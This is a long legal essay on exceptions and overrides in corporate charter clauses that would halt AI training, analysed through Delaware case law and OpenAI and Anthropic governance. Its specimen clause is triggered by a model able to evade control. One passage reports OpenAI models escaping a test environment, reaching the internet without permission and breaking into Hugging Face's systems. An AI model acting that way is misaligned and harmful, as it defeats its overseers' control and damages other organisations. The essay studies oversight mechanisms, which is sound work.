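# Exceptions and Overrides in Corporate Charter Clauses That Halt AI Training

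## What a charter stop clause is and what an exception does to it

A charter stop clause is a provision in an AI company's charter, or certificate of incorporation, that forbids further frontier training once a defined danger sign appears. The charter is the document that legally creates the company, and frontier training is the training of its most capable new models. The danger sign might be a test result showing that a model can help someone build a biological weapon, or that it can escape its operators' control. People who propose such clauses usually include exceptions for the directors' legal duties to the company, government orders, national-security requests, and research meant to make AI safer. They usually also include some way to lift the halt.

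As of early December 2026, no frontier developer has published a charter with a mandatory training halt, and no court has ruled on one. The evidence for how one would work therefore comes from court cases on similar wording, the governance documents of OpenAI and Anthropic, and moratoria in other fields. Most of the difficulty lies in the exceptions, because a loosely worded exception can leave directors about as free as they were before, even if the halt itself is strict.

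### Why a charter binds directors more firmly than a policy

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic, like most large American companies, are Delaware corporations. Section 141(a) of Delaware's General Corporation Law puts a corporation's business under the direction of its board, "except as may be otherwise provided" in the statute or in the charter. Vice Chancellor Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate disputes, has called the section the source of Delaware's "board-centric" model. The words about the charter make a stop clause possible. Under the same section, if a charter takes a power away from the board, whoever the charter names exercises it instead. A charter can therefore forbid directors to train a model and also let someone outside the board decide when the ban applies.

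Section 102(b)(1) also lets a charter limit and regulate the directors' powers, so long as it does not conflict with Delaware law. The Court of Chancery examined the limits of this permission in a 2004 case about the shoe company Maxwell. According to FindLaw's *Jones Apparel*, the court had rarely done so before, and the two earlier decisions on the section had not addressed whether a charter could remove a statutory power completely. Maxwell's charter fixed the record date for action by written consent, which determines which stockholders may take part. The statute otherwise lets the board pick that date. The court upheld the charter provision and read both sections as leaving charters wide room to restrict directors. The case supports a stop clause but does not settle whether one would be valid, because picking a record date is a much smaller power than deciding whether an AI company may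 train AI.

The charter also has force because stockholders have agreed to it. Open Casebook, a collection of free law textbooks, describes a certificate of incorporation as contractual because the first stockholders can, at least in theory, negotiate its terms, and later ones take their stock on the existing terms. An investor who buys into a company with a stop clause therefore accepts that the company may have to stop training.

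A company can rewrite its own policy without the stockholder vote that a charter amendment normally needs. For example, OpenAI uses a policy called the Preparedness Framework to decide when a model is safe enough to release. It includes a commitment to stop further development once a model reaches a "critical" level of capability in certain fields. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European rules. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign run by staff of two advocacy groups that monitor OpenAI's restructuring, points out that the second document omits this commitment. The older framework is still in effect, but California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the newer one, so the commitment to stop now appears only in the document with the weaker sanction.

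Contracts fall somewhere in between. In Seavitt v. N-able (2024), Vice Chancellor Laster held that governance arrangements outside the charter violate section 141(a) if they deprive the board of a significant part of its authority. A week later, an amendment that Delaware's legislature had already passed took effect. It allows more contracts of this kind with stockholders, which weakens the objection that they violate section 141(a). The charter is still the only place that section 141(a) itself names for such limits.

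### Fiduciary duty, business judgment and the public benefit corporation

Directors owe fiduciary duties to the corporation and its stockholders when they use the discretion the charter leaves them. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and the duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company rather than for themselves. Courts enforce both duties with restraint. Under the business judgment rule, a judge presumes that informed, disinterested directors acting in good faith made a proper decision, and does not ask whether it was wise. A board that spends two billion dollars on a failed training run has normally not breached either duty.

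OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose charters name a public benefit they must promote. The law firm Cooley explains how this changes directors' duties in *Court holds Revlon duties don't apply to PBC* (2026). Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation may weigh other people's interests only if doing so also benefits the stockholders financially. PBC directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests against the interests of those the company materially affects and against the stated benefit. The statute protects directors in how they strike this balance by setting a low bar. A director satisfies the duty if the decision was informed and disinterested and at least some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it.

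The Court of Chancery issued its first decision on these duties in July 2026, in Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park, a dispute over a change of control. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, concludes that a PBC board should now have "significant protection and flexibility" if it is well informed, has no conflict and acts with a rational purpose. The law firm Akerman notes that the judge left open the possibility of a stricter review, "PBC enhanced scrutiny", like the review courts apply when a company sells control of itself. A decision to continue training a model is not a sale of the company, so a court would more likely apply the milder review.

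### A specimen clause

The following clause is an illustration, and no company has adopted it. "The Evaluator" stands for an outside testing body that the charter would name elsewhere.

> 1. *Trigger.* A halt begins on the day the Evaluator certifies in writing that one of the corporation's models can evade the corporation's control.
> 2. *Prohibited training.* During a halt the corporation shall not train any model whose training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations in total.
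> 3. *Exception.* Paragraph 2 does not apply to training necessary to repair a security flaw in a model that customers already use.
> 4. *Decider.* The Evaluator decides whether paragraph 3 applies.
> 5. *Override.* A halt ends when the Evaluator certifies in writing that the corporation can reliably control the model that caused it.

The threshold in paragraph 2 counts all the computing that goes into a model, so it applies even to a small amount of extra training on a large existing model. Without paragraph 3, a company that found a vulnerability in a product used by millions of people could not fix it with more training.

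A halt never applies to repairs under the exception in paragraph 3, so they can continue from the first day. All other training must wait for an override under paragraph 5. Who decides whether a given run is really a repair matters as much as the exception or the override. If a clause names nobody, the court decides. The exception for security repairs is modest, and more contentious exceptions, such as those for fiduciary duty or a government order, would also go in paragraph 3.

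### Breach of the charter, or review of the board's judgment

Suppose the Evaluator certifies the trigger when the company is halfway through a training run that has cost a billion dollars. The directors want to finish it because they sincerely believe a less careful rival will otherwise overtake them, and they may be right.

None of this helps them under the specimen, because the run is over the threshold and the Evaluator has not found that it repairs a security flaw. A stockholder can sue, and the judge only has to compare the charter's words with what the company is doing. If the two conflict, the company is in breach, and the court can declare the breach and order the run to stop. The business judgment rule does not protect the board, because it covers only choices that directors have the power to make, and the charter has removed their power to make this one.

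In a slightly different version of the clause, paragraph 3 covers training that "the board determines in good faith to be necessary" to repair a security flaw, and paragraph 4 is deleted. The company's engineers tell the board that the finished model will be far better than any existing tool at finding flaws in the product customers use, and the directors resolve that the run is necessary. When the same stockholder sues, the judge decides whether the directors informed themselves, whether any of them had a disqualifying interest, and whether they believed what they resolved, but not whether the run is necessary.

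That case is much harder to win. Under section 141(e) of the Delaware Code, directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on reports from the company's own officers and employees, who in this example are the people whose project the halt would end. Any evidence of bad faith would be in the company's files. Akerman reports that the court in Drakes Landing repeatedly faulted the plaintiffs for suing without first using their legal right to inspect the company's books and records.

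There are decent reasons to prefer the second wording. Directors know the company better than a judge does and can act within hours. An outside evaluator can make mistakes, run short of money, or come under the influence of the company it tests. A drafter might reasonably fear a halt that blocks an urgent repair more than a board that abuses its discretion. But the second wording replaces the charter's ban on the training with a requirement that the board meet and reach a view before the training goes on.

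### OpenAI's undertakings

OpenAI has come closest to a stop clause. In October 2025 it reorganised its for-profit business as a PBC controlled by its nonprofit parent. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, agreed not to object in return for certain undertakings. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the fullest version of these undertakings, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists most of them.

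One of them is a true charter provision. Relying on section 141(a), the PBC's charter requires its directors to consider only the company's mission, and not the stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. This is a serious restriction on a Delaware board, and it shows that a leading AI company can accept such a restriction and still raise money. But it limits only the directors' reasons and leaves the decision to them. A director who thinks humanity will be better off if OpenAI reaches AGI before anyone else can vote to continue a dangerous training run on mission grounds alone.

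The undertakings also allow the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the nonprofit's board, to require OpenAI to reduce risks. The measures it can require include "halting the release of models or AI systems", even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee may halt a release but has no duty to, so if it sees an alarming test result and does nothing, it may have judged badly but has not broken a rule.

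The power that the memorandum spells out also concerns release, and blocking a release does not prevent damage that a model does beforehand. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of at least one other company, which turned out to be Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, the trouble began two months earlier, when models still in training found a way to reach the internet without permission.

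The committee may also have some say over training. Its remit covers "model development and deployment", and the undertakings promise it an effective approval right over the PBC's actions relating to safety and security. A large training run could count as such an action. But the approval right depends on a contract between the nonprofit and the PBC, and OpenAI has not published the contract or explained what it counts as "safety and security".

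Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model, that its requests for more data had held up others, and that it had met no pushback. So the power is real, but Not For Private Gain doubts that it is adequate. The committee consists of part-time board members, the campaign found no public sign that it has its own staff, and as of September every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the board of the company that the committee oversees. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had any part in the decisions that led to the Hugging Face break-in. These critics thought the restructuring was a loss for the public, and several of their arguments rest on what OpenAI has not disclosed rather than on proof of neglect. Still, the power works only if the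 committee is willing to use it and has enough information to know when it should.

That summer, OpenAI paused some training and evaluation work as its next model, Astra, approached the "critical" level for cyberattack skills, and on 18 August it announced further steps to slow down while it prepared new safeguards. Ten days later it restarted its largest training run. Not For Private Gain notes that by September OpenAI had classed Astra as critical but had still not written the safeguards for critical models into its Preparedness Framework. The restart may have been sensible, but OpenAI made the decision itself, under its own policy. Under the specimen clause, it would have needed the Evaluator's certificate first.

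### Anthropic's purpose clause

The relevant part of Anthropic's charter is its statement of public benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, gives the purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. The wording has barely changed. The programmer Willison (2026) compared earlier versions and found that the 2021 charter referred to humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement", while later ones refer to humanity's long-term benefit. The prospectus also sets out the three-way balancing duty that every PBC board has.

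Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an account of its own governance, accurately describes the purpose clause as giving the company's board "legal latitude". If the directors stopped training and a stockholder sued over the lost profits, the clause would be a good defence. It would be nearly as good a defence if they continued training despite a warning sign, since the purpose includes developing advanced AI and the directors could say that they had weighed the risk. Experts interviewed for *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press report (Ortutay, 2026), thought that Anthropic's structure gives it wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society. A trust with no financial stake can elect most of the directors, but it "cannot determine the everyday decisions of these directors", as the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis told Ortutay.

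*The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), a conference presentation, compares OpenAI's nonprofit parent with Anthropic's trust and concludes that corporate form "widens the freedom to choose" without guaranteeing the choice. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, is more pessimistic about how boards will use that freedom. It argues that OpenAI and Anthropic gave their boards "outsized discretion" to protect them from profit-minded stockholders but left them exposed to employees and technology partners who also hold large stakes in future profits. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, pressure from staff and Microsoft brought him back within days. If that diagnosis is right, an exception that depends on the board's judgment is weakest in the situation a stop clause is written for, when halting is expensive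 and everyone around the board wants to continue.

### Slowing down without a duty to

The AI industry discussed slowing down in the autumn of 2026, but those discussions produced no charter halt. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reports that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging companies to slow the pace of frontier development, and that other major developers backed the call. Later that month, the heads of the largest AI companies signed safety standards with President Trump. The standards are voluntary and carry little legal weight, as the headline of CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) suggests.

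Anthropic's prospectus followed in October. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows the industry, inferred from it in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators working inside the company but will not otherwise slow the frontier on its own, and wants the rest to apply across the industry. On the company's first day of stock-market trading in November, Amodei said in an interview that Anthropic could drive at 200 miles an hour but has chosen something more like 90, putting the surplus into building its models "in the right way" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*). Its directors could choose the higher speed next year without amending the charter.

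## How courts decide whether an exception applies

Because a charter is a contract among the stockholders, Delaware courts give its words their ordinary meaning and do not add terms just because a sensible company would have wanted them. A court that reads a stop clause this way will hold directors to a halt even when they have good reason to dislike it, and will let them rely fully on an exception even if it was drafted too broadly.

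### Plain words and missing exceptions

AB Stable v. MAPS Hotels shows how strict courts can be. In September 2019, MAPS agreed to buy fifteen American luxury hotels from AB Stable for $5.8 billion. Until the sale closed, AB Stable had to run the business in the ordinary course, consistently with its past practice. When the pandemic came, AB Stable closed two of the hotels and cut staff and services at the others, much as other hotel owners were doing, and MAPS refused to complete the purchase.

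The Court of Chancery ruled for MAPS in 2020. According to Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Court of Chancery Permits Buyer to Terminate Merger*, Vice Chancellor Laster accepted that the changes were reasonable but held that they broke the promise. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed in December 2021. The promise required AB Stable to run the hotels consistently with their past practice, and the parties had not written in an exception for reasonable responses to an emergency. AB Stable could have asked MAPS for consent, which MAPS could not unreasonably withhold, but it made the changes without getting it.

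Suppose that during a halt under the specimen clause, the company discovers that a model used in hospitals sometimes recommends dangerous doses of a drug. The cause is errors in the training data, not an attack, and the quickest fix is a large amount of further training. Paragraph 3 covers only security flaws, so on the reasoning in AB Stable a judge would enforce the halt, even while agreeing that most responsible companies would retrain the model. The company would have to withdraw the model from hospitals or find a fix that needs less training. A drafter who wants to allow retraining in such cases has to write another exception.

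Plain reading helped AB Stable on a different part of the contract. MAPS also argued that it could withdraw because the pandemic had caused a "material adverse effect" on the hotels. The contract excluded the effects of "natural disasters and calamities", and Laster held that the ordinary meaning of this phrase included pandemics, although the contract did not mention them. An exception with broad enough wording covers events that its drafters never thought of. Many people would call it a security flaw if users could persuade a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent. Fixing that flaw might take extensive retraining, and paragraph 3 would allow as much of it as was necessary.

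When a charter leaves a term undefined, judges consult a dictionary. The charter of CCSB Financial, which owns a savings bank, capped the votes of stockholders "acting in concert" but did not define the phrase. In *CCSB Financial Corp. v. Totta*, Chief Justice Seitz (2023) approved the trial court's use of Merriam-Webster and its conclusion that the phrase requires some agreement, arrangement or understanding about the shares. The company preferred a definition from federal banking rules, which also covers parallel action without an express agreement. Seitz rejected that definition because the company had not relied on it at trial and the charter never mentioned the banking statute.

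Courts would treat "train", "necessary" and "security flaw" the same way in a stop clause. If the drafters want one of these terms to have the meaning given in a particular statute or technical standard, the charter has to name that source. Otherwise the company and its stockholders will argue over dictionary definitions while the training continues.

### Who has to prove it

A judge may be unable to tell whether a training run was necessary. The side with the burden of proof then loses, so a drafter should know which side that is.

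In contract cases, a party relying on an exception must usually prove the facts that make it apply. Under the specimen, a stockholder would have to prove that a halt was in force and that the run exceeded 10^25 operations. The company would then have to show that the Evaluator had accepted the run as a repair. If the clause didn't say who decides, the company would have to prove that the run was in fact a necessary repair.

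But this starting point does not always hold. The charter of the software company ThoughtWorks required it to buy back an investor's shares "out of any funds legally available". The company refused to pay more because it had no such funds, so it seemed to be relying on an exception. Yet Justice Ridgely (2011), in *SV Investment Partners, LLC v. ThoughtWorks, Inc*, put the burden on the investor to show that the funds more likely than not existed. One explanation is that the words about funds were part of the promise itself, so an investor suing on that promise had to show that there were such funds. In Totta, too, the plaintiffs had to prove that the board had misapplied the voting cap.

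A small change in drafting could therefore shift the burden of proof. Suppose paragraph 2 forbade "training other than necessary security repairs" and paragraph 3 were deleted. The ban would cover the same runs, but the company could argue that the stockholder now has to prove, mostly from the company's own files, that a run was not a necessary security repair.

One sentence in the charter would settle who must prove that an exception applies. For firms that sell credit-repair and similar services, the Delaware Code's *Burden of proving exemption* (2025) places the burden "on the person claiming the exemption". A stop clause could likewise place it on the corporation. It could also require clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the ordinary balance of probabilities, so that the company would lose close cases. No court has ruled on such a sentence in a stop clause, but the courts'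 objections have been to charter terms that help directors escape review, which this sentence would make harder.

### Five wordings, from strict to loose

If a drafter deletes paragraph 4 of the specimen, which names the decider, the exception for repairs could take any of these forms:

1. "training necessary to repair a security flaw";
2. "training that the board reasonably determines to be necessary to repair a security flaw";
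3. "training that the board determines in good faith to be necessary to repair a security flaw";
4. "training that the board determines in its sole discretion to be necessary to repair a security flaw";
5. any of these, followed by "and the board's determination shall be conclusive and binding".

If the charter simply refers to "training necessary to repair a security flaw", the judge normally decides on the evidence whether the training is necessary. The directors' opinion counts only as far as it is persuasive. ThoughtWorks's charter had a provision of this kind, separate from its share buyback provision. It required the investor's consent for any contract worth $500,000 or more a year that was outside the ordinary course of business or missing from the company's annual budget. In 2005 the company tried to arrange a $10 million line of credit without consent, arguing that it needed none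 because its internal "operating plans" included its lines of credit.

In *ThoughtWorks, Inc. v. SV Investment Partners, LLC* (2006), the investor had a right to approve the company's budget, but the company had stopped submitting one after a disagreement in 2002. Vice Chancellor Lamb did not accept that an operating plan was a budget. He also looked at how the company had behaved before the dispute. When it wanted an earlier $3 million credit line, its general counsel had emailed the investor late at night, asking for signed consent by the next morning. That made it hard to believe the general counsel's testimony that the company had never needed consent. An AI company that relabelled an ordinary training run as a "security refresh" would face a similar inquiry, and its engineers' messages would probably matter more than the label.

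The phrase "reasonably determines" lets the board decide whether an exception applies, subject to review by a judge. The board's decision can stand even if it was wrong, as long as a reasonable board with the same information could have reached it. A stockholder could win by calling security experts to testify that nobody competent would respond to a minor vulnerability with a three-month training run on the company's largest cluster, even if every director sincerely believed the run was justified.

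If the clause uses "in good faith" instead of "reasonably", the directors' sincere belief is enough, as with the billion-dollar run described earlier. The same experts could still testify, but only to suggest that the directors did not believe what they had stated in their resolution. A judge can infer bad faith from a decision that no honest person could defend, but few boards with competent lawyers will make such a decision.

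"In its sole discretion" is even looser, because only the decision-maker's view counts. A corporate board with sole discretion still owes its fiduciary duties, so it may not use the exception to enrich its own members. The other limit is the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, an unwritten term in every Delaware contract.

### The implied covenant of good faith

A stockholder who loses on the wording of a stop clause usually cannot rely on the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing to enforce the clause's purpose. *Tips From Del. Decision Nixing Major Earnout Damages Award* (Crofton, Croke and Lin, 2026) describes the covenant as a narrow doctrine that lets a court imply a term where a gap in the contract threatens what the parties reasonably expected when they signed it.

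The Delaware Supreme Court applied the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing narrowly in January 2026, in Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors. Johnson & Johnson had bought Auris Health, a maker of surgical robots, for $3.4 billion. Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Clarifies Implied Covenant of Good Faith and Fair Dealing* (2026) explains that Johnson & Johnson also promised to pay up to $2.35 billion more if certain regulatory and sales milestones were met, and to make "commercially reasonable efforts" to meet them. The agreement specified a route to regulatory approval that later became unavailable. The Court of Chancery held that the implied covenant required Johnson & Johnson to pursue another route. It awarded more than $1 billion in total, but the Supreme Court disagreed about the implied covenant and set aside the part of the award based on it.

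The specimen clause has a similar gap. If the Evaluator closes down, nobody can certify a trigger, so no halt can begin, and nobody can certify that a halt already under way is over. A court might appoint a substitute, but after Johnson & Johnson a drafter would be unwise to count on it. The charter should name a successor or explain how to choose one.

The seller's representatives did better on the express promise. The Supreme Court upheld most of the trial court's ruling, including the finding that Johnson & Johnson had not made the efforts it owed. Potter Anderson's *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* notes that such clauses require a buyer to make efforts but leave it some discretion over how. Letting a party choose how to keep a promise is thus much less dangerous than letting it decide whether the promise applies. A stop clause could safely let the board choose how to shut down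 a training run over the first few days of a halt.

The implied covenant does restrain deliberate evasion. Potter Anderson's *Recent Earnout Decisions by Delaware Courts Provide Implied Covenant Lessons* describes a buyer that, in bad faith and apparently at a cost to the business, avoided collecting customers' payments or cut revenue to escape paying the seller. That conduct may have breached the covenant. An AI company might similarly plant a vulnerability in its own product so that it could carry out a very large repair. But a board that has sole discretion and badly wants to finish a run will more likely find a real flaw and take a broad view of what repairing it requires, and the implied covenant does little to prevent that.

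### ThoughtWorks and sixteen quarters of deference

The dispute over ThoughtWorks' shares produced three rulings on exceptions to a charter duty. ThoughtWorks, a software consultancy based in Chicago, sold preferred stock to a group of investment funds known as SVIP for $26.6 million in April 2000. Both sides expected the company to list its shares within a year or two. If it did not, the charter let SVIP require the company to redeem the stock, meaning buy it back for cash, after five years.

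The charter contained two exceptions. The company could hold back money that was not "legally available" for redemption, and money that the board had designated as necessary for working capital (the cash for day-to-day operations) "for the fiscal year of the Redemption Date".

The technology bubble burst and the listing never happened. By 2005 redemption would have cost about $43 million. A bank approached 45 possible lenders for the company, and the largest loan offered was $20 million. On 1 July, four days before the redemption date, the directors met to decide how much the company could pay. It had about $1.3 million in cash, but would soon owe $1.2 million in wages and $200,000 to MasterCard. The directors resolved that the company needed more working capital than it had in cash, and redeemed nothing.

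ThoughtWorks then asked the Court of Chancery to declare that it could hold back working capital every year until it had paid SVIP in full. This would have limited SVIP indefinitely to what the board thought the business could spare. Lamb ruled against the company in June 2006 because the exception covered only the fiscal year of the redemption date, which was 2005. From 2006 onwards, the company had to use all its legally available funds. The drafting history supported this reading, since ThoughtWorks had once proposed a working capital exception with no time limit and SVIP had answered with the one-year version that went into the charter. The company also could not show that it had believed in its broader reading before it sued. It had spent two years on what it called the "Solving the Put Program", which would have been largely unnecessary if the board could postpone payment whenever cash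 was short.

The company's need for working capital was as real in 2006 as in 2005, but the exception still ended on the date in the charter. That is encouraging for a stop clause. If paragraph 3 allowed repairs only during the first ninety days of a halt, a court would very probably enforce that limit, even if the company found another flaw on the ninety-first day.

That left the exception for funds that were not legally available. SVIP demanded $45 million in August 2006. The board took advice from lawyers and the consultancy AlixPartners, and found that the company could pay $500,000. The board repeated this assessment every quarter. In March 2010, for example, AlixPartners estimated the company's available cash at $1 million to $3 million. The directors, who had just learned that a significant customer was falling behind with its payments, declared a redemption of $0.00.

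Over sixteen quarters the board approved redemptions eight times, for a total of $4.1 million. Unpaid dividends kept accumulating at 9% a year, so SVIP's claim grew faster than the company paid, reaching $66.9 million by April 2010. SVIP refused to hand in its share certificates for the small sums on offer. It sued for the whole amount, arguing that "funds legally available" meant the company's surplus, roughly its assets minus both its debts and the stated value of its stock. SVIP's expert valued the company's equity at between $68 million and $137 million.

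Vice Chancellor Laster (2010), in *SV Investment Partners, LLC v. ThoughtWorks, Inc*, rejected the argument with the help of several dictionaries. "Funds" are cash or something that a company can readily turn into cash, and surplus is only a number on a balance sheet. He quoted a treatise on the subject: "No one ever received a package of surplus for Christmas." Whether ThoughtWorks had funds that it could pay out without becoming insolvent was a matter of judgment, and Laster would not substitute his own. SVIP would have to prove that the board had acted in bad faith, had relied on unreliable methods and data, or had reached a figure so far off the mark that it amounted to actual or constructive fraud. (Constructive fraud is conduct that the law treats as fraud without proof of an intent to deceive.)

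SVIP proved none of these. Its expert had valued the company without considering how much cash it could pay out and still survive, or how it might raise the money. Laster called the board's process "impeccable". The board had approached seventy sources of finance. The best firm offer would have provided about $23 million on condition that every holder of the preferred stock gave up their shares, but SVIP had declined.

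ThoughtWorks did not have the money. Nothing in the rulings suggests that the directors were hiding cash or avoiding a debt they could have paid, so the case is evidence of how far a court will defer to a board, not of a board abusing an exception. Laster distinguished a 1942 New Jersey case in which directors had spent more on expanding the business than the company owed its preferred stockholders. The court in that case ordered the company to take steps to redeem the stock. An AI company that kept identifying repairs to make while its new models became more capable would resemble the New Jersey company more than ThoughtWorks.

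The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed in 2011 on a narrower ground. Ridgely repeated the three-part test for decisions about surplus, but held that SVIP had failed to prove its case even under its own definition of "funds legally available". Richards, Layton & Finger's *SV Investment Partners, LLC v. ThoughtWorks, Inc* (2012) points out that the court did not decide whether that phrase means the same as surplus.

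Drafters may find it uncomfortable that Laster deferred to the directors under the exception for unavailable funds, which did not say who decides. The exception for working capital, by contrast, expressly named the board as decider and expired after a year. The unavailable-funds exception read like an objective fact, the strictest of the five wordings, yet Laster gave the directors almost as much room as "determines in good faith" would have. He reasoned that working out what a company can afford to pay is a "judgment-laden exercise" and that the directors had carried it out with care.

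"Necessary to repair a security flaw" calls for judgment too. Engineers can disagree about whether a flaw needs a week of retraining or a new model, just as accountants can disagree about solvency. A company would cite ThoughtWorks and ask the judge to defer to the board, even if paragraph 3 did not mention it. A stockholder could reply that Delaware law has long left questions of surplus to directors and forbids a company to redeem its shares if that would make it insolvent, whatever the charter says, but no such rule requires an AI company to train models. The stockholder's argument seems stronger, but a drafter can avoid the risk by naming the Evaluator or by replacing "necessary" with a measurable limit, such as a maximum amount of computing for each repair.

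Telling the board which side to favor would help less. The charter in SVIP required ThoughtWorks to value its assets "at the highest amount permissible" when working out what it could pay. Laster held that this did not remove the need for judgment and could not create cash where none existed. A sentence telling directors to interpret paragraph 3 narrowly would probably fail in the same way, because they would still decide what counted as narrow.

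Laster also listed ways SVIP could have protected itself without having to win a dispute over the exception's wording. It could have lent the money instead of buying stock. It could also have bargained for the right to force a sale of the company, or for the right to elect a majority of the board while any redemption remained unpaid. With that last right in place, directors who relied on the exception to withhold payment would have lost control of the board.

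### "Conclusive and binding" in CCSB v. Totta

The strongest wording on the scale has fared worst in court. CCSB's charter barred any person from voting more than 10% of the stock, and treated a group acting in concert as one person. It let the board decide who belonged to such a group, and made any decision reached in good faith and on the information reasonably available "conclusive and binding" on the corporation and its stockholders.

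Three of the seven board seats came up for election in January 2021. A company owned by David Johnson, a longtime stockholder, nominated three candidates to run against the board's. Just before the meeting, the directors concluded that Johnson was acting in concert with several allies, including his friend David Watson. They told the inspector of elections not to count 37,175 shares owned by Watson's company. The board's candidates won 359,336 to 322,859, but would have lost by 698 votes if the inspector had counted those shares.

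The Court of Chancery disregarded the words "conclusive and binding" and decided for itself whether Johnson and Watson had acted in concert. There was some reason for suspicion, because Watson's company had bought 19,500 of its shares from Johnson eight days before the date that fixed who could vote, and Watson then voted for his own son. But he testified that he had no agreement with anyone about his votes, and the court believed him. The court also noticed that the directors had investigated nobody on their own side. The bank's president kept a "cheat sheet" of friendly stockholders and had arranged 23 purchases by the company and its insiders from people he considered friendly, though the company insisted that those people were not acting in concert.

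The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed. Seitz explained that a judge normally asks first whether the charter and the law authorise a board's action, and then whether the action is equitable. CCSB's reading of its charter would have required the judge to skip the first question and apply the business judgment rule to the second. But a board that improperly interferes with an election breaches its duty of loyalty, and section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's corporation law forbids a charter to free directors from liability for disloyalty. CCSB could not avoid that limit through a charter clause requiring the court to accept whatever the directors had found.

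If a stop clause used the same words, a stockholder would ask the judge to decide first whether the charter permitted the training. A judge who agreed would have to determine whether the run really was a necessary repair, and could not rely on the board's resolution to settle that. The directors' record would also matter. If the board had refused to treat similar work as a security repair when an outside customer asked for it, it would struggle to explain why its own flagship run qualified.

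Totta may not reach that far, because it concerned an election in which the directors were defending their own side's seats. Directors who approve a training run may have no comparable personal interest, and section 102(b)(7) lets a charter protect them from paying damages for mere carelessness. Seitz did not decide whether section 102(b)(1), the general permission for charter provisions, covered CCSB's wording, because the plaintiffs had not argued that it didn't. The trial court had reasoned more broadly that no charter can prevent the Court of Chancery from applying equitable principles to a board's decision unless a statute expressly allows it. A stockholder in an AI company would want the broader reasoning to prevail, unless the directors held enough stock or options to put their loyalty in question.

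A drafter could get most of what CCSB wanted by making the directors' good-faith belief the condition for an exception. CCSB's charter relied on a separate fact, whether certain people were acting in concert, and made the board's view of it final. When the court disregarded the language making the board's view final, it could still decide the fact itself. An exception for "training that the board determines in good faith to be necessary" leaves no separate fact to decide. A judge who finds that the directors honestly held that belief has applied the charter in full. This milder wording may therefore protect a board better than "conclusive and binding" does.

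CCSB's directors seem to have understood the value of deciding when a rule applies. In 2015 Johnson asked them to waive the voting cap for him. They replied that they had no authority to "simply waive" it, although they could determine whether it applied to any particular stockholder. An AI company's board could similarly say that it cannot lift a halt but can decide that next month's training run is a repair, to which the halt does not apply.

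The ruling is less of a problem for paragraph 4 of the specimen. The Evaluator is not a director, so making its decision final would not let directors excuse their own disloyalty. The charter should still specify when a court may overturn the decision, for example if the Evaluator took a bribe or misread what paragraph 3 covers. Otherwise, a company that dislikes the decision will probably sue and ask for permission to train in the meantime.

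All this depends on the developer being a corporation. Seitz contrasted corporations with limited partnerships and limited liability companies, whose founders may remove fiduciary duties by agreement. In the Boardwalk litigation, described in Justia's *Delaware Supreme Court Opinion Summaries*, the partnership agreement disclaimed the general partner's fiduciary duties and conclusively presumed that the partner acted in good faith when it relied on a lawyer's advice. An AI developer organised in one of these forms could let its managers decide that a halt does not apply, with almost no court review, and investors would have to notice that term before investing.

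## Exceptions for fiduciary duty

A drafter may qualify a stop clause with the words "except as required by the directors' fiduciary duties". Lawyers know the phrase from merger agreements, where it solves a problem that mostly doesn't arise in a charter. In a charter, the phrase could therefore have no effect, or it could give the board back the decision that the clause took away.

### Fiduciary outs in merger agreements

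When a board agrees to a merger, the stockholders usually vote on it weeks or months later. In the meantime, the buyer wants the directors to stop looking for other offers. If a much better offer arrives, directors who have promised to ignore it must break either the promise or their duty to the stockholders. A fiduciary out releases the company from the promise in that situation.

The buyer also needs the fiduciary out, because a court may refuse to enforce a promise that leaves directors unable to do their duty. The Delaware Supreme Court's *CA, Inc. v. AFSCME Employees Pension Plan* (2008) reviews two earlier examples. In *Paramount v. QVC* (1994), Paramount had agreed with its favoured buyer, Viacom, not to discuss a competing bid with QVC. The court struck down the promise and held that Viacom never had any rights under it. In *Quickturn v. Shapiro* (1998), Quickturn faced a hostile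 takeover and adopted a defence that a newly elected board could not remove for six months. The court struck that down too, because section 141(a) gives every new board full power to manage the company, and it noted that nothing in Quickturn's charter limited that power.

In both cases, the directors had made the restriction themselves, without any authority for it in the charter, so the cases don't show that every rule binding directors needs a fiduciary out.

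### CA v. AFSCME and the missing exception

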